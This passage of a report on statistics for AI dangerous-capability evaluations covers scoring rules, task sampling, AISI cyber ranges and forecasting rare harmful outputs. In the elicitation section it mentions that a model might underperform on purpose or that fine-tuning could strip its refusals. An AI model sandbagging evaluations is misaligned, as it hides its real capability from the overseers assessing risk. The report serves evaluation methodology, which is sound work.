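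The right figure depends on the attacker. If the attacker can retry with almost no penalty and can tell when an attempt works, as when developing an exploit against their own copy of a program, the relevant measure is success in at least one run. If a failed attempt sets off an alarm or uses up months of laboratory work, the average is more relevant. Success in every run matters when the same step has to work several times in a row, for instance on five machines in the same network. Requiring two or three successes mainly protects against a grader that sometimes passes a failed attempt.

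A low average success rate can make a model look safer than it is when retries are cheap. The AI security company Irregular therefore also calculates the expected cost per success. If a run costs \$20 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs \$400 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford.

### Why the number of runs has to be fixed

If a task counts as solved when the model succeeds at least once, every added run makes an exceedance more likely, even though the model has not changed. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five runs, and a 99% chance in 100 runs.

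Repeating runs and counting any success as a solve can greatly increase a model's chance of being designated high-risk. The binomial rule for 20 tasks designates a model that solves five or more. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task in any one run has a 0.3% chance of meeting that trigger with one run per task, and a 49% chance with five runs per task if any success counts.

Oregon's rule for toxic substances in rivers had the same flaw. In its 2012 assessment, the state listed a water body as impaired if at least two samples exceeded the limit, however many were taken. *Integrated Reporting Improvements* (Anthony and McConaghie, 2017), a paper for the state's environmental agency, points out that taking more samples therefore raises the chance of a listing, even if the water is no more polluted. A river that exceeds the limit 5% of the time has a 1% chance of being listed with four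 samples, 34% with 24 (the median for a listing in Oregon) and 81% with 60, which is ten years of the state's routine monitoring. Of the 111 listings for toxic substances, 26% were based on exactly two exceedances.

The rule also discouraged people from submitting long records to the state, since more data could only hurt them. Anthony and McConaghie proposed a binomial test instead. A developer has the same incentive to run fewer tests if any single success puts its model in a stricter tier.

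The simplest remedy is to fix $k$ before testing, ideally at the number of attempts a realistic attacker could afford. An evaluator who has made more runs than that can still report the result for $k$. If a model succeeded in $c$ of $m$ runs, the chance that a random selection of $k$ runs contains a success is

$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

A task solved once in ten runs counts as half a solve at $k=5$. Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula, averaged over tasks, and recommend reporting the average and the all-runs figure alongside it.

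Still, a single success is sometimes enough to show that a model meets a capability threshold. If the threshold is being able to break into a particular system at all, and an expert confirms that the model did so, failures in other runs don't undo the finding. The success rate then affects the attack's cost and practicality. The objection to an at-least-once rule is strongest when evaluators compare models tested with different numbers of runs, or apply a cut-off chosen for one number of runs to a different number.

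### Irregular's results for Astra and Sol

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. One of its test suites, CyScenarioBench, has ten long attack scenarios. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company builds them from real incidents, with simulated networks, monitoring tools and employees. Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on average, compared with 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

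Under a hypothetical cut-off of 60%, Astra would fall just short on its average success rate but far exceed it on the share of scenarios solved at least once. The two figures also don't show how reliable Astra is. It might succeed about two times in three on each of nine scenarios, or always on five and less than a quarter of the time on four others. Irregular does not say how many runs it made per scenario, so its count of nine out of ten scenarios solved at least once is hard to compare with another evaluator's.

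Irregular's suite of 22 shorter challenges has a similar gap. Astra solved 20 of them at least once, but its average success rate on the challenges about evading detection was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%.

The largest suite, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and devices. Nobody has planted flaws for the model to find, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be.

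| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, of 226 | 34 | 86 |

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method for turning such rates into a single level. The evaluator plots the success rate at each level of difficulty, chooses a cut-off such as 10%, and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. Irregular does not apply the method in its assessment of Astra, but the published rates are enough to illustrate it. A 10% cut-off would place both Astra and Sol at Hard, even though Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Both models exceed 10% at Hard, and neither solved an Elite challenge.

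The two models may well belong in the same tier if a tier depends on the hardest kind of target a model can ever break into. But the result is sensitive to the cut-off. At 20%, Sol no longer reaches even the Easy level, while Astra stays at Hard. At 35%, Astra passes Easy and Hard but fails Medium.

The last result is odd because, under this method, success should fall as difficulty rises. Sol's rates go up slightly from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Some of this could be due to chance, and some could be because Irregular's predictions don't match what models find difficult. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* acknowledges that a single prediction can be wrong and that success can depend on the run. Irregular therefore judges capability across the whole suite and gives separate credit for partial progress.

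The score of zero on Elite challenges is also weak evidence. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, they fit the totals of 34 and 86 only if the Elite band has at most about 26 challenges. With zero successes in 26 challenges, the true success rate could still be up to 11% at 95% confidence. So even under favourable assumptions, the results don't show that either model's success rate on Elite challenges is below 10%.

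### How much repeated runs are worth

Five runs at one task usually carry less information than one run at each of five tasks. If the task happens to be easy for the model, all five runs will probably succeed, and the evaluator learns little about other tasks. The intraclass correlation measures how strong this effect is. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between tasks,

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2},$$

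where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs at the same task. If the model always solves some tasks and always fails the rest, $\rho$ is 1 and repeating a run adds nothing. If the success rate is the same on every task, $\rho$ is 0 and each run counts in full.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) measured it with 64 runs per question on two sets of questions that models answer using tools and searches. The values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. Estimates from few runs tend to be too high. For one model on the hardest questions, two runs gave 0.43 and 64 runs gave 0.30. An overestimate at least leads to claiming too little precision rather than too much.

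From the correlation an evaluator can calculate the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the standard formula for $n$ tasks with $m$ runs each:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 tasks, five runs each and a correlation of 0.48, the 100 runs give the precision of about $100/2.92 \approx 34$ independent runs. Doubling to ten runs per task raises this only to 38, and no number of runs on these 20 tasks can raise it above $20/0.48 \approx 42$.

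Repeated judgments of a single item are equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent judgments, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times each. On one dataset the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

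The number of tasks therefore matters much more than the number of runs. At a correlation of 0.48, a budget of 100 runs buys the following:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 68 |
| 20 | 5 | 34 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |

In the invented hospital example, the interval from 52% to 78% assumed that all 50 runs were independent. If runs on the same network have a correlation of 0.48, the 50 runs on ten networks provide only as much information as 17 independent runs, and the interval widens to roughly 43% to 84%. The evidence that the model is above the 60% cut-off is then very weak.

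This correction is easy to overlook. Mustahsan and colleagues themselves give a formula for error bars that treats every run as independent, although another formula in the same paper correctly separates the two sources of variance. For the 20 tasks with five runs each, the first formula would make the error bars too narrow by a factor of 1.7. If a model fails all 100 runs, the safe upper bound on its success rate is still 14%, the bound for 20 trials, rather than 3%, the bound for 100.

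### When to add tasks and when to add runs

For a fixed number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spreading them over as many tasks as possible until the tasks run out. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give an error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each. This is the right advice if tasks already exist. But building a realistic network or setting up a rack of phones can cost far more than a run, and then it pays to use each task several times. If building one task costs as much as $C$ runs, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

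$$m = \sqrt{C\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs per task. At a correlation of 0.48, that is two runs if a task costs as much as four runs, and ten if it costs as much as 100.

Repeating runs is also more useful than adding tasks when the question is about particular tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into one specific kind of industrial controller learns nothing from adding web servers to the test. More runs also help when comparing two models on a fixed set of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of the whole set per model, and a difference of 1 point takes 36. Those numbers apply to the 500 tasks in the set, and more runs can't show whether the better model would also do better on other tasks.

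For a designation, the developer usually wants to know about targets outside the test, so new tasks should generally take priority over repeat runs. A reasonable compromise is to run every task a few times, which reveals the tasks with inconsistent results, and then use most of the remaining budget for new tasks. If the evaluator instead reruns only the tasks the model has so far failed, and counts any success, the at-least-once problem returns.

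### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

Users of a released model make far more attempts than any evaluator can, so a dangerous answer too rare to appear in testing may still appear in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to extrapolate from a small set of test requests to a much larger number.

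A request that fails once may still have a small chance of working, which they call its elicitation probability. In their method, the evaluator estimates this probability for every request in the test, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the evaluator then predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

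For this, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which is also used to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. Under the method's assumptions, $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, $Q(100)$ is 0.01% and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 0.1%. Then $-\log Q(n)$ has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by another quarter gives about 0.6% for $Q(10{,}000)$, and once more gives about 2% for $Q(100{,}000)$. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.

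The method was tried on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 1,000 requests in the test and up to 90,000 in the simulated deployment. Its forecast for the most effective request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. It gave an underestimate, which is falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

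However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by several orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most effective request would work more than half the time.

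The method relies on test requests and real requests coming from the same distribution. People who misuse models adapt their requests to what works, and Jones and colleagues did not test for such shifts. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but real ones can involve billions of requests. The forecast also depends on only ten values, so it is sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

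For designations, the method is better suited to measuring how often safeguards fail than what a model can do. An evaluator could in principle apply it to attack tasks by estimating the success rate on each one and forecasting the highest rate among 50,000 hardened systems. But the evaluator could not extrapolate the tail of the distribution from twenty hand-picked tasks, and would need hundreds drawn at random from those systems, with enough runs on each to measure a small success rate.

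## Choosing tasks and scenarios that represent the threat

Most of the formulas so far assume that the tasks are a random draw from the situations that matter, but evaluators usually build or pick the tasks themselves. The tasks may be an unrepresentative sample of the set they came from, and that set may itself differ greatly from the situations in which someone would get hurt.

In the invented hospital example, the ten mock networks might stand for all the hospital networks in one country. Whether they are a fair sample depends on how the evaluator chose them, but whether they resemble the threat depends on other facts, such as whether criminals break in through software flaws or phone staff and ask for a password. A test can meet either standard without meeting the other. Random questions from a large virology exam are a fair sample of that exam, but not of the work of making a weapon.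 An exact copy of one real hospital's network is about as realistic as a test can get, but it samples only one network.

### What hand-picked tasks can support

A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary if the evaluator sampled the tasks again in the same way. If the evaluator picked the tasks by hand instead of sampling them, the interval has no defined meaning beyond those tasks.

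Suppose 10% of hospital networks run an outdated remote-access program, and a model can break into those networks but no others. An evaluator who picks 20 hospitals at random will see about two successes. Another evaluator bases 20 tasks on news reports of past break-ins, most of which involved that program, and sees 15 successes. The Wilson interval for 15 out of 20 runs from 53% to 89%, which excludes the true 10%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Task selection can also make the estimate too low. Evaluators have reason to drop tasks that older models already solve, because those tasks no longer distinguish between models, and the remaining tasks may be harder than the real targets.

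*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two meanings of a score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy only covers questions similar to those in the test, so it doesn't measure the threat if the whole set is unlike it.

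Few benchmarks choose their tasks at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used any random sampling and 7.0% used nothing else. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. One of their examples is a maths exam that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Most of these benchmarks don't test dangerous abilities, but tests that do are probably no better, since their tasks cost more to build.

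Hand-picked tasks are still useful because a model that breaks into a particular network has shown that it can do so, however the evaluator chose the network. Evaluators can also pick tasks that let them generalize by argument instead of by statistics. If a model solves a task harder than nearly every real target, it can probably manage the easier ones. It probably can't carry out a real attack if it fails a much easier task.

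The ranking by difficulty is the weak point. NIST found that the difficulty question writers assigned to a set of hard science questions was only weakly related to how difficult they were for models. Success rates on Irregular's FrontierCyber suite suggest the same problem in cybersecurity, since they didn't fall steadily as predicted difficulty rose.

### Tasks that share a source

Evaluators often make several tasks from the same material, for example five challenges on one program, or ten variants of one scenario with different names and addresses. A model that can handle one of them can often handle the others, so each extra task adds less information.

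The correction has the same form as the one for repeated runs. Let each source supply $m$ tasks, let each result have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two tasks from the same source. The sum of the $m$ results then has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2.$$

If the tasks were independent, only the first term would remain. Dividing the whole expression by $m\sigma^2$ gives the design effect:

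$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

This is the denominator in the earlier formula for the effective sample size, and the standard error grows by its square root.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested in November whether this formula from survey statistics predicts what happens in real evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school maths problems from templates. Qiu had a small maths model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and recorded how much the score varied between sets.

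| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation (points) | Usual 95% intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The usual interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula is based on 100 problems and doesn't account for which templates they came from. About three quarters of the variation in success was between templates, so a second variant of the same problem added little information.

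With $\rho = 0.74$ and ten variants per template, the formula predicts that the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74} \approx 2.8$. Qiu measured 3.5 on held-out problems. The measured factor was higher because the comparison set, which had one problem per template, was unusually precise. It used much of the template pool, including 30 of the 40 hardest templates, and drawing $t$ of $T$ templates without replacement multiplies the between-template variance by $1 - t/T$. With this correction, the predicted factor was 3.49 and the measured factor was 3.52. A developer deciding on a designation mostly wants to know about a large population of real targets, not a small pool of templates, and in that case Qiu recommends the uncorrected factor of 2.8.

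The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from 12 code repositories. Repositories accounted for about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. The score's standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 random tasks and 9.0 with 40 tasks from two repositories. The typical ratio between the two was 1.25, so 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as $40/1.25^2 \approx 26$ random ones. Sampling from two repositories also made the score 3 to 4 points too low on average, because Qiu gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, whatever its size.

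Applied to a test with 20 tasks, the two correlations give very different effective sample sizes:

| Sources | Tasks per source | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.04 | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

Variants of a single attack scenario are probably closer to the right-hand column, and unrelated flaws in a single program are probably closer to the column beside it.

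An evaluator can estimate $\rho$ from earlier models' results on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten, although individual systems varied a lot. The evaluator can't get the same information from a concentrated test alone. When Qiu built intervals by resampling the repositories in the test, they contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. The correction also works less well for at-least-once scores. With 16 attempts per problem on ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time.

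### Stopping before the end of a benchmark

Evaluators who can't run a full benchmark sometimes run part of it. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) studied how large that part has to be to tell whether one AI agent beats another. Huang replayed finished public results as if the evaluator had stopped early. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the tasks in hundreds of different orders and checked whether the tasks seen so far supported the same verdict as the full set.

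The main stopping rule has two safeguards. The first requires coverage of each group of tasks, such as each repository in SWE-bench. If the evaluator has run $k$ of $N$ tasks, a group with $n_g$ tasks must have supplied at least $k n_g / N$ of those, rounded down, with a minimum of one. The second leaves the comparison unresolved when more than 5% of random resamples of the observed tasks give the opposite result. Huang considers a share of the benchmark sufficient when wrong verdicts stay below 5% in each direction, coverage failures stay below 5%, and no more than 25% of comparisons remain unresolved.

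| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to tell which agent is better | Share needed to tell whether one leads by over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Over 95% | 35% |

The difficulty on SWE-bench Lite arises because some agents are almost equally good, and it largely disappears when the evaluator only cares about large differences. On SWE-bench Verified, the coverage requirement seems to matter more. After a quarter of the tasks, the rule made few mistakes, but only because it left 94% of comparisons unresolved.

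The coverage requirement is strict. A plain random quarter of the tasks failed it in 99.96% of replays on AppWorld and SWE-bench Lite, presumably because some group nearly always fell short by chance. Failing the requirement doesn't mean that a random sample misleads. Running the cheapest tasks first is worse. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter cost 11.5% as much as the full benchmark but never met the coverage requirement, and it gave the wrong verdict in four of the five comparisons where the tested agent led by more than 5 points.

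Huang's percentages apply to those finished benchmarks and don't predict results on new tasks. A designation also compares a model with a cut-off, not with another model. But the "unresolved" verdict is still useful here. If a developer has run a fifth of its planned tasks without an exceedance, the result is usually unresolved, and the developer shouldn't report the model as below the cut-off.

### One scenario with 32 steps

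The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs some of its cybersecurity tests on "ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to complete the range, in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

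Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists the 32-step range as a single task scored by 32 milestones. The steps form a chain, so a model that gets stuck halfway may never attempt the rest, and an average of 22 steps isn't a success rate of 69%. This can also make a failure misleading. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial control systems. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness against industrial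 systems.

Repeated runs measure how reliably a model can attack this one network. Three successes in ten runs give an interval of 11% to 60% for the true success rate, and six in ten give 31% to 83%. If two equally capable models had ten runs each and nine successes in total, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time. The count of full takeovers is therefore weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better, although that version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The average number of steps completed also shows progress among models that never finish.

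Results from the range can't establish what share of corporate networks a model could break into. Even if AISI had picked the network at random from all corporate networks, one success would show at 95% confidence only that the share is above 5%, and one failure only that it is below 95%. A hundred more runs on the same network wouldn't change either bound. AISI doesn't use the ranges in its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, because it had only two ranges.

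The Last Ones also had no active defenders or defensive software. The attack began after someone had gained access to the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that, once someone had access, Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems, but it could not conclude that the model could attack well-defended ones. This conclusion extends slightly beyond the one network tested, but it seems fair given how weak the defences were.

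### A more realistic scenario is still one scenario

AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

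With 12 successes out of 12, the model's success rate on this network is above 78% at 95% confidence, but this result doesn't measure its success rate on other networks. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet it took over AISI's hardened network every time it finished. Both findings can be true because the targets were different, but a developer deciding whether the model can attack "hardened" systems would get opposite answers from the two tests.

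Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the differences between Zero Energy and a real company. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to monitor them or respond to an attack. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services directly, so they started from a better position than AISI intended. All of this made the attack easier. But the network also lacked real users and the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in most companies, and their absence probably made the attack harder.

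The NCSC interprets the test alongside its own knowledge of British companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, but warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. This is an argument from difficulty, as described above, and it doesn't show how large that share is.

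Evaluators test so few scenarios partly because each one takes a lot of work. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy.

Outside cybersecurity, tests often resemble the threat less closely. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A test of written plans, however well sampled, would have suggested a larger effect than the laboratory trial found.

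### Sampling by route to harm

A developer can deal with both problems by starting from the harm and first listing the routes by which someone could cause it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) states that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. For each route, CSIS recommends stating the harmful outcome, who is attempting it and what they already have, which obstacle the model removes, and which human and physical obstacles remain. The same model may help a trained criminal group a great deal but help a novice without equipment very little.

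The second step is to sample within each route. The evaluator lists the real targets on that route, such as the remote-access products that hospitals use, and picks from the list at random. With few tasks, a single random draw across all routes is more likely to miss a small route. For example, a route that makes up 5% of the targets would be missing from 20 random tasks 36% of the time. Within a route, the tasks should come from as many sources as possible. If the evaluator can't build a task for a chosen target, they should name the substitute in the report, because targets that are hard to copy may also be hard to attack.

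The third step is to report the results by route. Here is how a report might look for the hospital example:

| Route | Tasks | Sources | Solved | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a device connected to the internet | 5 | 5 products | 0 | Products the evaluator couldn't buy |
| Stolen staff password | 5 | 5 networks | 4 | Nobody monitoring the logins |
| Supplier's remote access | 5 | 1 supplier | 0 | All other suppliers |
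| Infected software update | 5 | 5 programs | 0 | Checks by the software's maker |
| Deceiving staff by phone | 0 | – | – | The whole route |

The model solved four of 20 tasks, one short of the five that the binomial rule requires for a designation. But attackers choose their route, and the model solved four of the five tasks that began with a stolen password. Judging each route separately creates more chances for a false alarm, but hardly enough to explain this result. If the model's true success rate were 10% on every route, the chance of four or more successes on any of the four tested routes would be about 0.2%.

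The three zeros also differ in how much they rule out. Five failures on five unrelated products are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on that route. Five failures against one supplier may provide little more evidence than a single failure, which is consistent with a rate of up to 95%. The developer knows nothing about the phone route, and a report that gave only the total would hide this.

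For each gap, the evaluator should say whether it makes the test easier or harder than a real attack, and whether closing it could change the designation. In the password row, somebody monitoring the logins might have stopped all four successful attacks, so the most useful next test would be a repeat with monitoring. AISI plans something similar for Zero Energy. According to Mathur, the next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can measure a model's ability to get in separately from what it can do afterwards.

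## Eliciting the model's full ability

A model may fail a well-chosen task because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator didn't give it what it needed. In the invented hospital test, the model might fail because the run hit the one-hour limit, it had no program for scanning the network, or the prompt was unclear about the goal. Its scaffold, the software around the model that passes it information, carries out its commands and manages its memory, might have lost its notes. The model might also have refused because its developer trained it to decline such requests, in which case further training, called fine-tuning, could remove the refusals. It might even have underperformed on purpose. Failure for any of these reasons wouldn't show that the model couldn't break in.

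Evaluators should treat a low score as a lower bound on the model's ability, since an attacker who sets the model up better may get better performance from it. The gap can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites research in which one Claude model solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

### Why more tasks don't remove the bias

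Suppose a model would break into 65% of hospital networks if it had a day for each, but only 45% if it had an hour, and the cut-off for designating it high-risk is 60%. In a one-hour test with one run on each of 20 networks, the model has a 6% chance of exceeding the cut-off by luck. With 500 networks it has almost no chance, because the larger test measures the one-hour success rate more precisely. The larger test is therefore more likely to miss a model that would exceed the cut-off if it had a day.

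Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how far extra tasks can help when the aim is to rank models. They analysed about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, each with only two or three scaffolds, and estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the rankings would hold up with other tasks and scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise this reliability by at most about 0.10. With $n_a$ scaffolds and unlimited tasks, the ceiling on one benchmark is

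$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance that arises because some scaffolds suit some models better than others. If the second variance is half the first, the ceiling is 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.80 with two.

The problem is worse for a cut-off than for a ranking. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, so its effect doesn't appear in this formula. But it could put every model below the cut-off.

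### What larger computing budgets change

The computing budget is probably the easiest part of elicitation to study, because an evaluator can raise it in steps while keeping everything else the same. Evaluators often set it as a limit on tokens per run, counting both input and output.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets often ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which were AISI's own cybersecurity tests, they reused earlier results from ten models on a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network. The study covered 12 models in total.

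Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it. On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit a new answer up to 999 times, but the run ended early if the model kept repeating itself.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
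|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Where typical budgets cover a range, the table gives the gain from the top of the range, which makes SWE-Bench Pro look less sensitive to the budget than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

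A score that stops rising doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because some tasks may be faulty in ways that a larger budget can't overcome. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro problems and repaired or removed 480 of them. In one, the hidden tests expected an app's name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions didn't mention this. None of the five systems solved the problem before the instructions included this detail, and all five did afterwards. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 of the original problems, so faulty tasks may explain part of their flat result.

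On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. On The Last Ones, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

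For cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are probably also the most relevant to a serious attack. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

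Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones did. A developer that reuses last year's budget to keep results comparable may therefore underestimate the new model by more than it did the old one. AISI's remedy is to compare models at equal budgets across a wide range of budgets.

### Projecting beyond the cap

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising when the test stops. If $y(\text{cap})$ is the success rate at the largest budget and $y(\text{cap}/2)$ the rate at half of it, the slope at the cap is

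$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They describe the remaining growth as weak if the slope is below 1.

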